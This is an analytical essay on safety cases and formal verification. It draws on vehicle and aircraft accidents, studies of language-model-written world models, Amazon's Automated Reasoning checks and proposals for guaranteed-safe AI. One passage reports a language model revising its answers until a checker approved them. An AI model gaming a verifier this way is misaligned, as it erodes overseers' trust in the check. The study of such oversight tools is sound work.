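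On 2 September 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire after refuelling in mid-air and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no fire suppression system. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod's manufacturer wrote the aircraft's safety case, which took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, according to Haddon-Cave (2017) in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss had no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon".

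In a case like this, the list of hazards serves as the model, and labels record how serious each hazard is and whether anyone has dealt with it. According to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed XV230, number H73, was among them. The engineers had therefore included the dangerous state in their model but had not finished assessing it. They still handed over the whole document as complete, and that label was misleading.

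In the executive summary, Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". He also mentions evidence against it: fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that raised no alarm, and an ageing fleet whose retirement date kept moving back. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, the leaks were a defeater that nobody recorded. Many military safety cases also described aircraft as designed and ignored their age.

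The manufacturer was not solely responsible. *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the Review, examines years of reorganisation and financial pressure in the defence ministry. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted responsibility for failings in its procedures and apologised. The government later created a Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently. DE&S, the ministry's procurement organisation, counts this among the most significant results of the Review.

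### Uber: a pedestrian without a past

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and the operator supervising it was looking down towards a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

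The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the car's model of other road users in detail. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal, such as following a lane. Three rules turned out to matter:

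- A pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk had no goal.
- An object classified as "other" counted as standing still.
- When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

The software changed its classification of Herzberg repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
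| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators as finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the final report, however, the software could predict that someone would cross mid-block as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one, so the third rule probably did more damage than the first. The sensors tracked her movement across the road, but the software discarded that history each time it changed her label.

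The car still had more than enough room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when its software predicted that Herzberg would travel along the next lane. It was then about 74 metres from the point of impact. The software capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.8 mph needs about 42 metres to stop.

A further design choice delayed braking in the last second before the crash. If avoiding a collision needed harder braking than the limits allowed, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber's self-driving unit had introduced this delay because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, if maximum braking could no longer prevent the collision, the car was to slow down only gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. To reduce false alarms, the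 unit had accepted a higher risk of missing real dangers, and it relied on the operator to respond to them.

The unit had chosen the classes, the goals and the delay itself, and had switched off the emergency braking installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer. The NTSB found that the unit lacked both ways of assessing risk and staff with a background in safety management, so it is unlikely to have had an adequate safety case. A formal proof would not necessarily have helped. A theorem that the car always responds when an object's predicted path crosses its own could have been true on the night of the crash, because the software did not predict that Herzberg's path would cross the car's until it was too late. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that objects keep their history when their class changes.

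### Cruise: the wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. Roughly a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car's collision detection system had labelled a frontal impact as a side impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car should have stayed where it was, but it tried to pull over to the kerb for safety. It had also failed to detect that it was already in the lane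 beside the kerb.

By then the car's model no longer included the pedestrian. The software had tracked her for more than half a minute, but lost her two seconds before the car itself hit her and recognised her only intermittently afterwards. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

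The pullover was supposed to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this industry term means only a stable stop, and that the document that defines it excludes safety from its scope. Dragging the pedestrian would have been consistent with a proof that the car always seeks a minimal risk condition after a side impact.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so this was the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, which Cruise filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), names the collision detection subsystem as the defective component. In another document, NHTSA quotes Cruise's explanation that the problem could occur with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". The recall affected 950 vehicles. Cruise had designed the response to collisions, and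 its model had no reliable way to represent a person under the car.

Cruise's public statement, published alongside the Quinn Emanuel report, called the first impact unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's analysis that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Some staff had called it an "insane hypothetical" to demand that the car track a person through such a collision. But a safety case needed to consider only a simpler situation, in which the car has just hit someone and can no longer locate them.

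Neither report establishes whether Cruise had a safety case for the pullover, since safety engineering was outside the scope of both. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report contains almost nothing about dealings between the two.

### Waymo: a duty not to get in the way

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, designed its driverless cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include school buses. American drivers must also stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. These two duties conflicted in the autumn of 2025.

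According to Waymo's account in the NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as impeding it or another priority vehicle, and those cars drove on while children might still be crossing. The rule against impeding predated the release and had not caused this behaviour. The new predictions made the label "impeding" apply in situations where it had not applied before, and the software ranked clearing the way above staying put.

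Waymo's engineers had chosen both the label and the ranking. The company noticed the first case on 22 September through its own monitoring, and finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on a recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the updated cars did better than human drivers in this situation. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

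The immediate cause of one later incident was a wrong label from a person, after the software had correctly stopped the car. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers is relevant, but it sets a low standard. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and its investigation was still open in March 2026.

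The regulator has not accepted that the update solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported on 9 November 2026 that NHTSA had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the query replaces the investigation NHTSA opened in October 2025 and is not a finding against the company.

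St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that Waymo replied it had received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and the police do not see every violation.

Waymo described its general approach to safety cases in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The recall report contains no safety case, so it is unclear how Waymo had argued that its cars would behave properly around stopped buses. Waymo would have needed to recheck any such argument in August 2025, because a change to one part of the software had altered when a label in another part applied.

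### Do safety cases reduce harm?

No controlled study seems to have compared similar systems built with and without safety cases. Such a study would be hard to arrange because governments tend to introduce safety cases together with new regulators and inspections, for example after a major accident. Accident inquiries are also a biased source of evidence because they don't cover the accidents that safety cases prevented.

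The Nimrod inquiry comes closest to direct evidence. It concluded in its executive summary that a safety case prepared with proper care would have identified the fire risks, and that XV230 would not have been lost. This is an informed judgement about what would have happened. The inquiry also supports the worry that a bad safety case is worse than none because it stops people looking for risks. Haddon-Cave called some safety cases "positively dangerous" for that reason, but still considers them invaluable when used properly.

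The most serious criticism is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because an engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave wrote that military safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", and gave the same warning about the tree diagrams, which start from the conclusion. Nancy Leveson has made a similar criticism and recommends looking for ways a system could be unsafe. The problem also occurs outside the armed forces. Witnesses told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London that auditors followed paper trails, and that people seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

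One reply is to change what the case concludes. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, argued that a case should try to show that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave went further and proposed the name "Risk Case". He also recommended that front-line operators and maintainers have a major role in writing the case. This is probably worth more than a new name, which is easy to adopt without changing anything else, because operators and maintainers know things that the designers do not and are the people who get hurt.

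Assurance 2.0 offers a second reply in its search for defeaters and its countercases. How much these would help depends on whether people could reasonably think of the defeater. Ground crews could have pointed out the Nimrod's fuel leaks. Anyone who has crossed a road away from a crosswalk could have asked how Uber's car would respond to a pedestrian doing the same. The Waymo fault would have been harder to foresee, because it arose from how an old rule interacted with a new method of prediction. Waymo found it by monitoring its cars in service, and much of the later evidence against the fix came from school districts, whose buses carry cameras that film passing traffic.

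## Can a language model write the state model?

Engineers spent years on the models behind ACAS X and driverless cars, and each model serves one kind of task. A general-purpose assistant may handle a refund and then a complaint about a manager, and nobody can build a model by hand for every situation it might meet. Some researchers therefore want a language model to write the state model from a description in ordinary words. A planning program or model checker would then use that state model.

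In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They wrote 44 scenarios: ten toy environments, nine games with known rules, 11 open situations involving such things as scarce resources, and 14 situations in which local customs may matter. The toy environments served only to test the scoring program. Five language models turned the other 34 descriptions into partially observable stochastic games, which extend an MDP to several players, each of whom may see only part of the state. The games in this study assign no values to outcomes, so somebody would have to add them before a checker could work out what any player ought to do.

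The study covers 410 first drafts and checks them at three levels:

- Mechanical validity: the state model runs, its probabilities add up to 1, and its states and actions fit together.
- Structural agreement: its states, actions and transitions match those of a reference.
- Meaning: it contains the elements the scenario requires and avoids assumptions the scenario does not support.

### Valid but different

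Each language model wrote three drafts for each of the nine games, for a total of 135. Of these, 134 were mechanically valid, but only 28 matched the reference exactly, and the mean structural agreement was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To calculate that score, a program first pairs up the players, states and actions of the two models, because they may have different names for the same thing. It then follows both models for three steps and compares where each action leads, with what probability, and where the game ends. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the draft reproduces, and precision is the share of the draft's structure that the reference supports. The score, called F1, is

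2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

A draft that reproduces 80% of the reference but is itself four-fifths extra material has a precision of 20% and an F1 of 0.32. These are the averages for the games:

| Language model | Coverage | Precision | F1 | Exact matches out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
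| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |

Llama 3.3 has the most exact matches even though it is about two years old, so the ranking probably reflects how much detail each language model adds more than how capable it is. In one game, the reference has two bid levels, but Claude Opus 5 wrote four, although the criteria for that game ruled out invented bids, and its draft grew to 101 states. The automatic check on meaning passed all 135 drafts, including this one.

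Djaffal and colleagues conclude that the main error in the games is added structure, because coverage exceeds precision for every language model. But coverage is low too, so the drafts also left out or rearranged much of the reference. In the open situations, omission was clearly the main problem. Four of the five language models had a precision of at least 0.77 there and a coverage below 0.4. (The references for these situations are lists of features, so the scores are not comparable with those for the games.)

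For verification, omissions are usually worse than additions. A proof that something never happens still holds if the model includes extra outcomes, as a conservative abstraction does, but missing outcomes undermine it. Extra actions are riskier than extra outcomes because they can create false obligations. Some drafts gave no player a choice between actions. Among the valid drafts the study compared for the open situations, all 11 by Claude Opus 5 gave at least one player a choice, but only one of the 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol did. A machine with only one possible action has obligations only about things that will happen anyway.

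Agreement varied more between games than between language models, from an average of 0.095 in one game to 0.634 in another. Djaffal and colleagues take this to suggest that some situations admit several reasonable state models, and that choosing among them is harder than writing valid code. The same language model also produced different state models from one attempt to the next. The researchers sent each prompt three times with the randomness setting at zero, and all three drafts matched the reference in only 4 of the 45 combinations of game and language model.

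### A dinner in Riyadh

In one of the cultural scenarios, a hospitality robot is arranging the seating for a corporate dinner at a private venue in Riyadh. The host company has asked for mixed-gender tables, but a venue employee privately tells the robot that the venue prefers men and women to sit apart. Djaffal and colleagues argue that a faithful state model should leave this disagreement open rather than resolve it based on the name of the country.

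GPT-5.6 Sol produced eight states and two possible endings. Qwen produced five endings, with states in which the host and the venue hold opposing positions. A designer might want the rule "do not change the seating until the host has heard the venue's objection", but can write it only if the language model included a state that records whether the host has heard the objection.

The researchers ran every cultural scenario with and without the name of the country. Naming the country lowered the average structural F1 for four of the five language models, by as much as 0.144 for Qwen, while the average score for meaning changed by no more than 0.019. In a scenario about an anonymous complaint against a manager, Llama's state model allowed the robot to go from evidence to punishment in two steps when the setting was India. When the setting was Native American in the United States, Llama wrote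 a chain of 16 states.

This is weak evidence that the country had an effect. Each language model wrote one draft of each version of each scenario, at a setting that deliberately adds randomness, so two drafts from the same prompt would also have differed. According to a note in the paper, DeepSeek's figures without a country are estimates based on the other language models, so only three of the four falls were measured. Some of the endings reported for the Riyadh dinner without its country, such as "complaint dismissed", seem to belong to the scenario about the manager. Djaffal and colleagues do not claim to have shown bias, and one of them judged by hand how serious the differences were.

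The main result has limits too. The researchers wrote the references themselves, so a draft that differs from one is not necessarily wrong. A draft scores lower if it divides the situation into finer or coarser states than the reference does, even if it is just as faithful. One of the hand-written toy models, which should have scored close to 1, scored only 0.68 for roughly this reason. For the games, the researchers switched off the step in which the language models reason through a problem before answering. Stronger systems that reason and revise may do better. People have not yet reviewed the drafts for meaning. The study also did not measure whether the differences would change a plan or a verdict, which matters most for verification. It does show that checking whether a draft is mechanically valid cannot replace any of this work.

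### From a conversation to a label

A program that checks ethical rules can be much simpler than a stochastic game and still depend on the same translation. Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump wrote one in C for *Formal Raising*. It describes each action an AI system could take with six yes-or-no labels, such as "endangers human life", "violates autonomy" and "deliberate lie". A table gives each property a priority: 100 for protecting life, 70 for autonomy, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. The program compares two actions at the highest priority where they differ and prefers the one with fewer violations there. Some properties, such as non-discrimination, are strict rules that take precedence over the rest.

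If an attacker asks where somebody is, the program ranks lying above telling the truth, because the truth endangers a life. Nobody has to write an exception for lies that save lives. The program still records the lie as a violation, so a reader can see the downside of the choice.

Suppose an assistant can either push a user towards a decision with misleading emotional pressure, or set out the facts and in doing so reveal something private about a third person. With the right labels, the first action violates autonomy and the second violates privacy. Autonomy ranks higher, so the program prefers the second action. If the labelling software mislabels the pressure as ordinary persuasion, the first action has no labelled violations and the program prefers it, although it compares the labels correctly in both cases. Drechsler and Plump make the same point with a similar example, and write that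 the guarantee is "conditional on the semantic abstraction", the step that turns a conversation into labels.

They also suggest that a language model could draft formal properties from policy documents, software could check the drafts for consistency, and human experts could approve them.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon already sells a service that works much like this. Companies use its Automated Reasoning checks to compare a chatbot's answers with their own rules on matters such as parental leave or mortgages. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, from the company's cloud-computing division, the process runs as follows:

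1. The customer uploads a policy document, and the service extracts variables and rules from it. The variables might be "works full-time", "months of service" and "eligible for parental leave". A rule might make full-time employees with more than 12 months of service eligible.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the exchange into values for those variables, such as "full-time: yes" and "months of service: 18", together with the claim the chatbot made.
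3. A solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can all be true together, tests whether the claim follows from the rules and the values.

AWS describes the third step as mathematically sound but warns that the second "may contain errors". The variables determine which differences between cases count, so they serve as a state abstraction. In AWS's example, a student says "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is fake, the student's claim may count as valid.

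The customer is responsible for reviewing the variables. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends looking for ones that are missing, unused or nearly identical, and involving the experts who wrote the document. A report links each variable and rule to the sentences it came from, so the experts do not have to read formal logic. Small differences are still easy to miss. The guide's example of a clear sentence gives leave to employees with "at least 12 months" of service, while its example of a formal rule requires more than 12. An employee with exactly 12 months is eligible under the sentence but not covered by the rule.

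The guide also advises customers to avoid subjective criteria, and gives "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" as an example of a sentence that works badly. This is sensible advice for software, but many ethical duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, depend on such criteria. If a company replaces the judgement these duties require with a threshold, it changes its policy.

AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the service generates a case that the rules allow, such as an employee who is eligible after three months, and a person decides whether it should be possible. The 12-month rule allows this case because it does not make anybody ineligible. In the second, the customer writes a question, an answer and the expected verdict to check whether the language models translate "2 years" as 24 months.

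Since June 2026, customers can also start a process that changes the policy until it passes their tests, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). This saves effort, but tests used this way are no longer independent evidence that the policy is right. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's proposal to adjust a car's weights until the car has the desired obligation has the same weakness.

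### What "99%" measures

When AWS launched Automated Reasoning checks, it claimed up to 99% accuracy. *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) calls this "verification accuracy", and *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) calls it "accuracy at detecting correct responses". The fullest published test is in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work for AWS. They report 99.4% "soundness", which they define as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100%.

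They tested 563 answers about policy documents three times each, with policies that no human had corrected. The table compares the service with a simpler version that translates each answer once, and with three language models that judge the answers directly and must all agree:

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
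| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Three language models as judges | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |

The service approved only 15% of the correct answers. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18, so "99%" is not the chance that an approved answer is right. The share of all decisions that were correct was 42.4%. An and colleagues defend their choice of measure by arguing that customers mainly want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval, and that a bank or hospital can pass unapproved answers to a person. That priority is reasonable if there are enough people to handle those answers.

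### Comparing several translations

The first two rows of the table show that requiring three independent translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10. But it also roughly halved approvals overall, which would have left about 14 wrong ones even if agreement were unrelated to correctness. On these figures, agreement is only weak evidence that a translation is correct.

Comparing several translations of the same requirement has worked better at finding unclear wording. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. A solver found that the translations of 12 requirements were not equivalent. One pair of requirements set limits for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, and the translations differed in how they treated a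 flow of exactly 200. After the language model rewrote the 12 requirements, all the translations were equivalent. The new wording is clearer, but only someone who knows the machine can confirm that it matches what the engineers meant.

Hall and Eiers also wrote a faulty version of every requirement. None of the faults made the specification inconsistent, so a check for contradictions missed them all. Comparison with the original translation caught 63 of the 64, but a new situation has no original to compare with. The remaining fault made a difference that the 85 variables could not express. The researchers had fixed those variables in advance and given the language model the same list every time. Their method therefore tests the rules but assumes that the choice of states is right.

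Another method checks a translation without needing a reference to compare it with. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed the test had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed, according to an automatic measure. But if the first translation drops an exception, the English version will probably lack it too, so the formal versions will agree and the test will miss the error.

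None of these comparisons can detect a gap that every translation shares. If three language models each describe the delivery robot's surroundings and none mentions wheelchair users, comparing their descriptions won't reveal the omission.

### What human reviewers add

An and colleagues measured the effect of human review on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy says that passengers get no refund if the flight operated and they did not travel, but it later lists exceptions, such as being denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both into rules without connecting them, which made it logically impossible for a passenger to have been denied boarding. After a person corrected problems like this, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers instead of 11, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test covered only one policy and 62 questions, and the reviewer had used about two thirds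 of the questions while making corrections.

Reviewers are more accurate when they can see what a formal policy implies. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) gave people a precise, readable summary of the requests that a computer system's access policy allows. On the hardest part of the task, their accuracy in reviewing policy changes rose from 39% to 93%.

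For state models, Djaffal and colleagues plan to have people read only the scenario and label each feature as one a model must include, may plausibly include or must not include. The middle category would allow for reasonable disagreement, which their present score cannot.

The difficulty is the time that review takes. The Ryanair review took several hours of work, which is little for a policy that a chatbot will apply thousands of times. But an assistant that writes a new state model for each situation may use each model only once, and nobody will spend hours checking the model behind a seating plan for one dinner.

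### Reporting that the model cannot decide

A checker can also withhold a verdict. When two actions have the same number of violations at every priority, the program in *Formal Raising* reports a tie, so that a person can decide or add a property that separates them. Amazon's service reports when its translations disagree and when an answer is right only under conditions missing from the answer. In a test with policies from six businesses, An and colleagues gave such findings to a language model to use in revising its answers. The share of answers that the service approved rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds, although the model was revising its answers to satisfy the service.

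These reports cover only the doubts that a model can represent. In the example of misleading emotional pressure, the wrong label produced a clear preference rather than a tie, so the program would have reported nothing.

Amazon's service partly deals with this by listing phrases that it recognised as relevant but could not match to any variable. AWS expects "fake doctor's note" to be one of them. The list points directly to a missing distinction, which neither a proof nor a vote among translations does. But it can include only what somebody wrote in the conversation, and a student with a fake note will seldom mention that it is fake. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service returns findings and does not block answers, so the company that runs the chatbot must decide what to do with an answer that contains an unmatched phrase.

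## Can validation of the model extend to open-ended AI?

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities for general-purpose AI, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification and the system meet the needs of users, developers or society. A model also needs validation. Engineers validated the models for ACAS X with radar records and for a car brake with a test bench. It is much less clear how anyone could validate a model for an assistant whose tasks range from booking flights to answering bereaved customers.

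### Guaranteed Safe AI

The best-known case for optimism is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. It proposes a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

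The paper grades the world model, the specification and the verifier on separate scales. The world model scale starts with no explicit model, then moves up through a learned black-box simulator, a model that human experts have fully audited, and a model proved to be a sound abstraction of basic physics. The top level is a guarantee for every possible world, which would need no model. The specification scale runs from no specification to a complete account of what people want in every context, and the verifier scale runs from no guarantee to a formal proof. A developer can combine a strong verifier with a modest world model, so readers need all three grades to judge how far to rely on the word "guaranteed".

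Dalrymple also set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Under its original plan, AI would help experts model particular domains, such as an electricity grid, and a "gatekeeper" would check another AI's actions against the model. This is a less ambitious task than modelling everything an assistant might encounter.

A conservative model doesn't have to be accurate, so supporters have a good reply to the complaint that nobody can model society accurately. Suppose an assistant handles email for a clinic, and the model lets the people who receive its messages do anything. A proof that the assistant never sends a medical record to an outside address then holds however those people behave. Supporters can also point out that testing relies on a model too, because a tester has to assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. When a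 model is written down, critics can at least see what it assumes and challenge it.

### Learning the model and measuring its error

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that the agent learn its world model and keep correcting it. The agent compresses what it observes into abstract states, and a model checker tests the specification on the result. The certificate covers whether the specification holds in the learned model and how far that model's predictions are from the real environment. If the safety margin shrinks, the agent collects more data or rejects a risky change to its policy.

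Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. After training in the main corridor, it finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never met a forklift there. A verifier that tracks where the data came from would mark the route as uncertified. In an unfamiliar setting, a language model would write a small world model as a program, a model checker would look for faults in it, and the language model would revise the program.

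This would be a real improvement on choosing an abstraction once and never revisiting it. It is still a research agenda, and Delgrange writes that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment.

Like a conformance test, a measured error covers only what someone chose to record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that, for learned models, two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact the agent needs to choose a safe action.

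### Proofs with millions of lines

The verifier has advanced more than the other parts. In September 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), this took 11 days and 13 million lines.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the same ability to software. Anthropic and the company Theorem started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. They turned what each test looks for into a property of the compiled program: for every input under 64 MB, it exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof checker Rocq checked them. The results cover 239 entry points in 123 open-source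 libraries. The headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the proofs' total length. The work took a few weeks, whereas experts spent years verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines.

Unlike a fuzz test, which tries only some inputs, these proofs cover every possible input. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a problem's size is no longer a good reason to think that nobody can verify it.

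The guarantee has limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the model assumes a single-threaded program that loads no external libraries, a fixed memory budget, a RISC-V processor and a simplified description of Linux. The proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries, and Claude could not prove some targets. Anthropic also notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different standard library.

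Others have started to close that last gap. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, as compiled for ARM processors. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checks, but people have to trust the about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the proof rests on.

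*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes similar work on x86, where the model has to cover far more detail. One routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in RISC-V and 316 in x86. The proof assumes, among other things, that the program runs on one specific processor and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

### Why a processor is easier to model than a conversation

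An instruction set lists the operations a processor can perform and the effect of each on memory and registers. It gives these proofs a kind of model that does not exist for social situations.

The most important difference is that manufacturers build the processor to match the description, so a chip is faulty if it adds two numbers and gets an answer that the manual rules out. Customers don't have to follow a manual, so if a bereaved customer reacts in a way that the model rules out, the model is wrong.

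The description is also reusable. Leip calls the execution model one-time work because every program for that processor can use it. Reuse also justifies careful review of the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs, but not of a model written for one seating plan.

Finally, engineers can easily test the model of a chip by running the same program on the model and on the real chip, with millions of inputs, and comparing the results. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) recommends this kind of comparison for checking any model of a program that a computer can run. Engineers can't test a model of a customer conversation this way, because they can't repeat the same conversation with the same customer a million times.

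Even in software, a formal model can fail to match the system when a language model writes it without such checks. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which leading language models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. When asked to describe one widely used program, Claude essentially reproduced a specification from the appendix of a well-known paper. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with the program.

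A verified program can also depend on unverified software. The blogger at kirancodes.me fuzzed a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, which supports the program while it runs.

### What a capable optimiser does with a gap

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such successes will not carry over to the threats people most fear from AI, because for many of them no precise enough model is foreseeable. One of his examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. Proving that it never makes anything harmful would require a model of what every sequence does inside a human body, which faster theorem proving does not provide.

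Supporters can answer that the machine could refuse to make any sequence that isn't on an approved list. This is a good answer, but it changes the claim from "never makes anything harmful" to "makes only what is on the list", and experts still have to decide what goes on the list.

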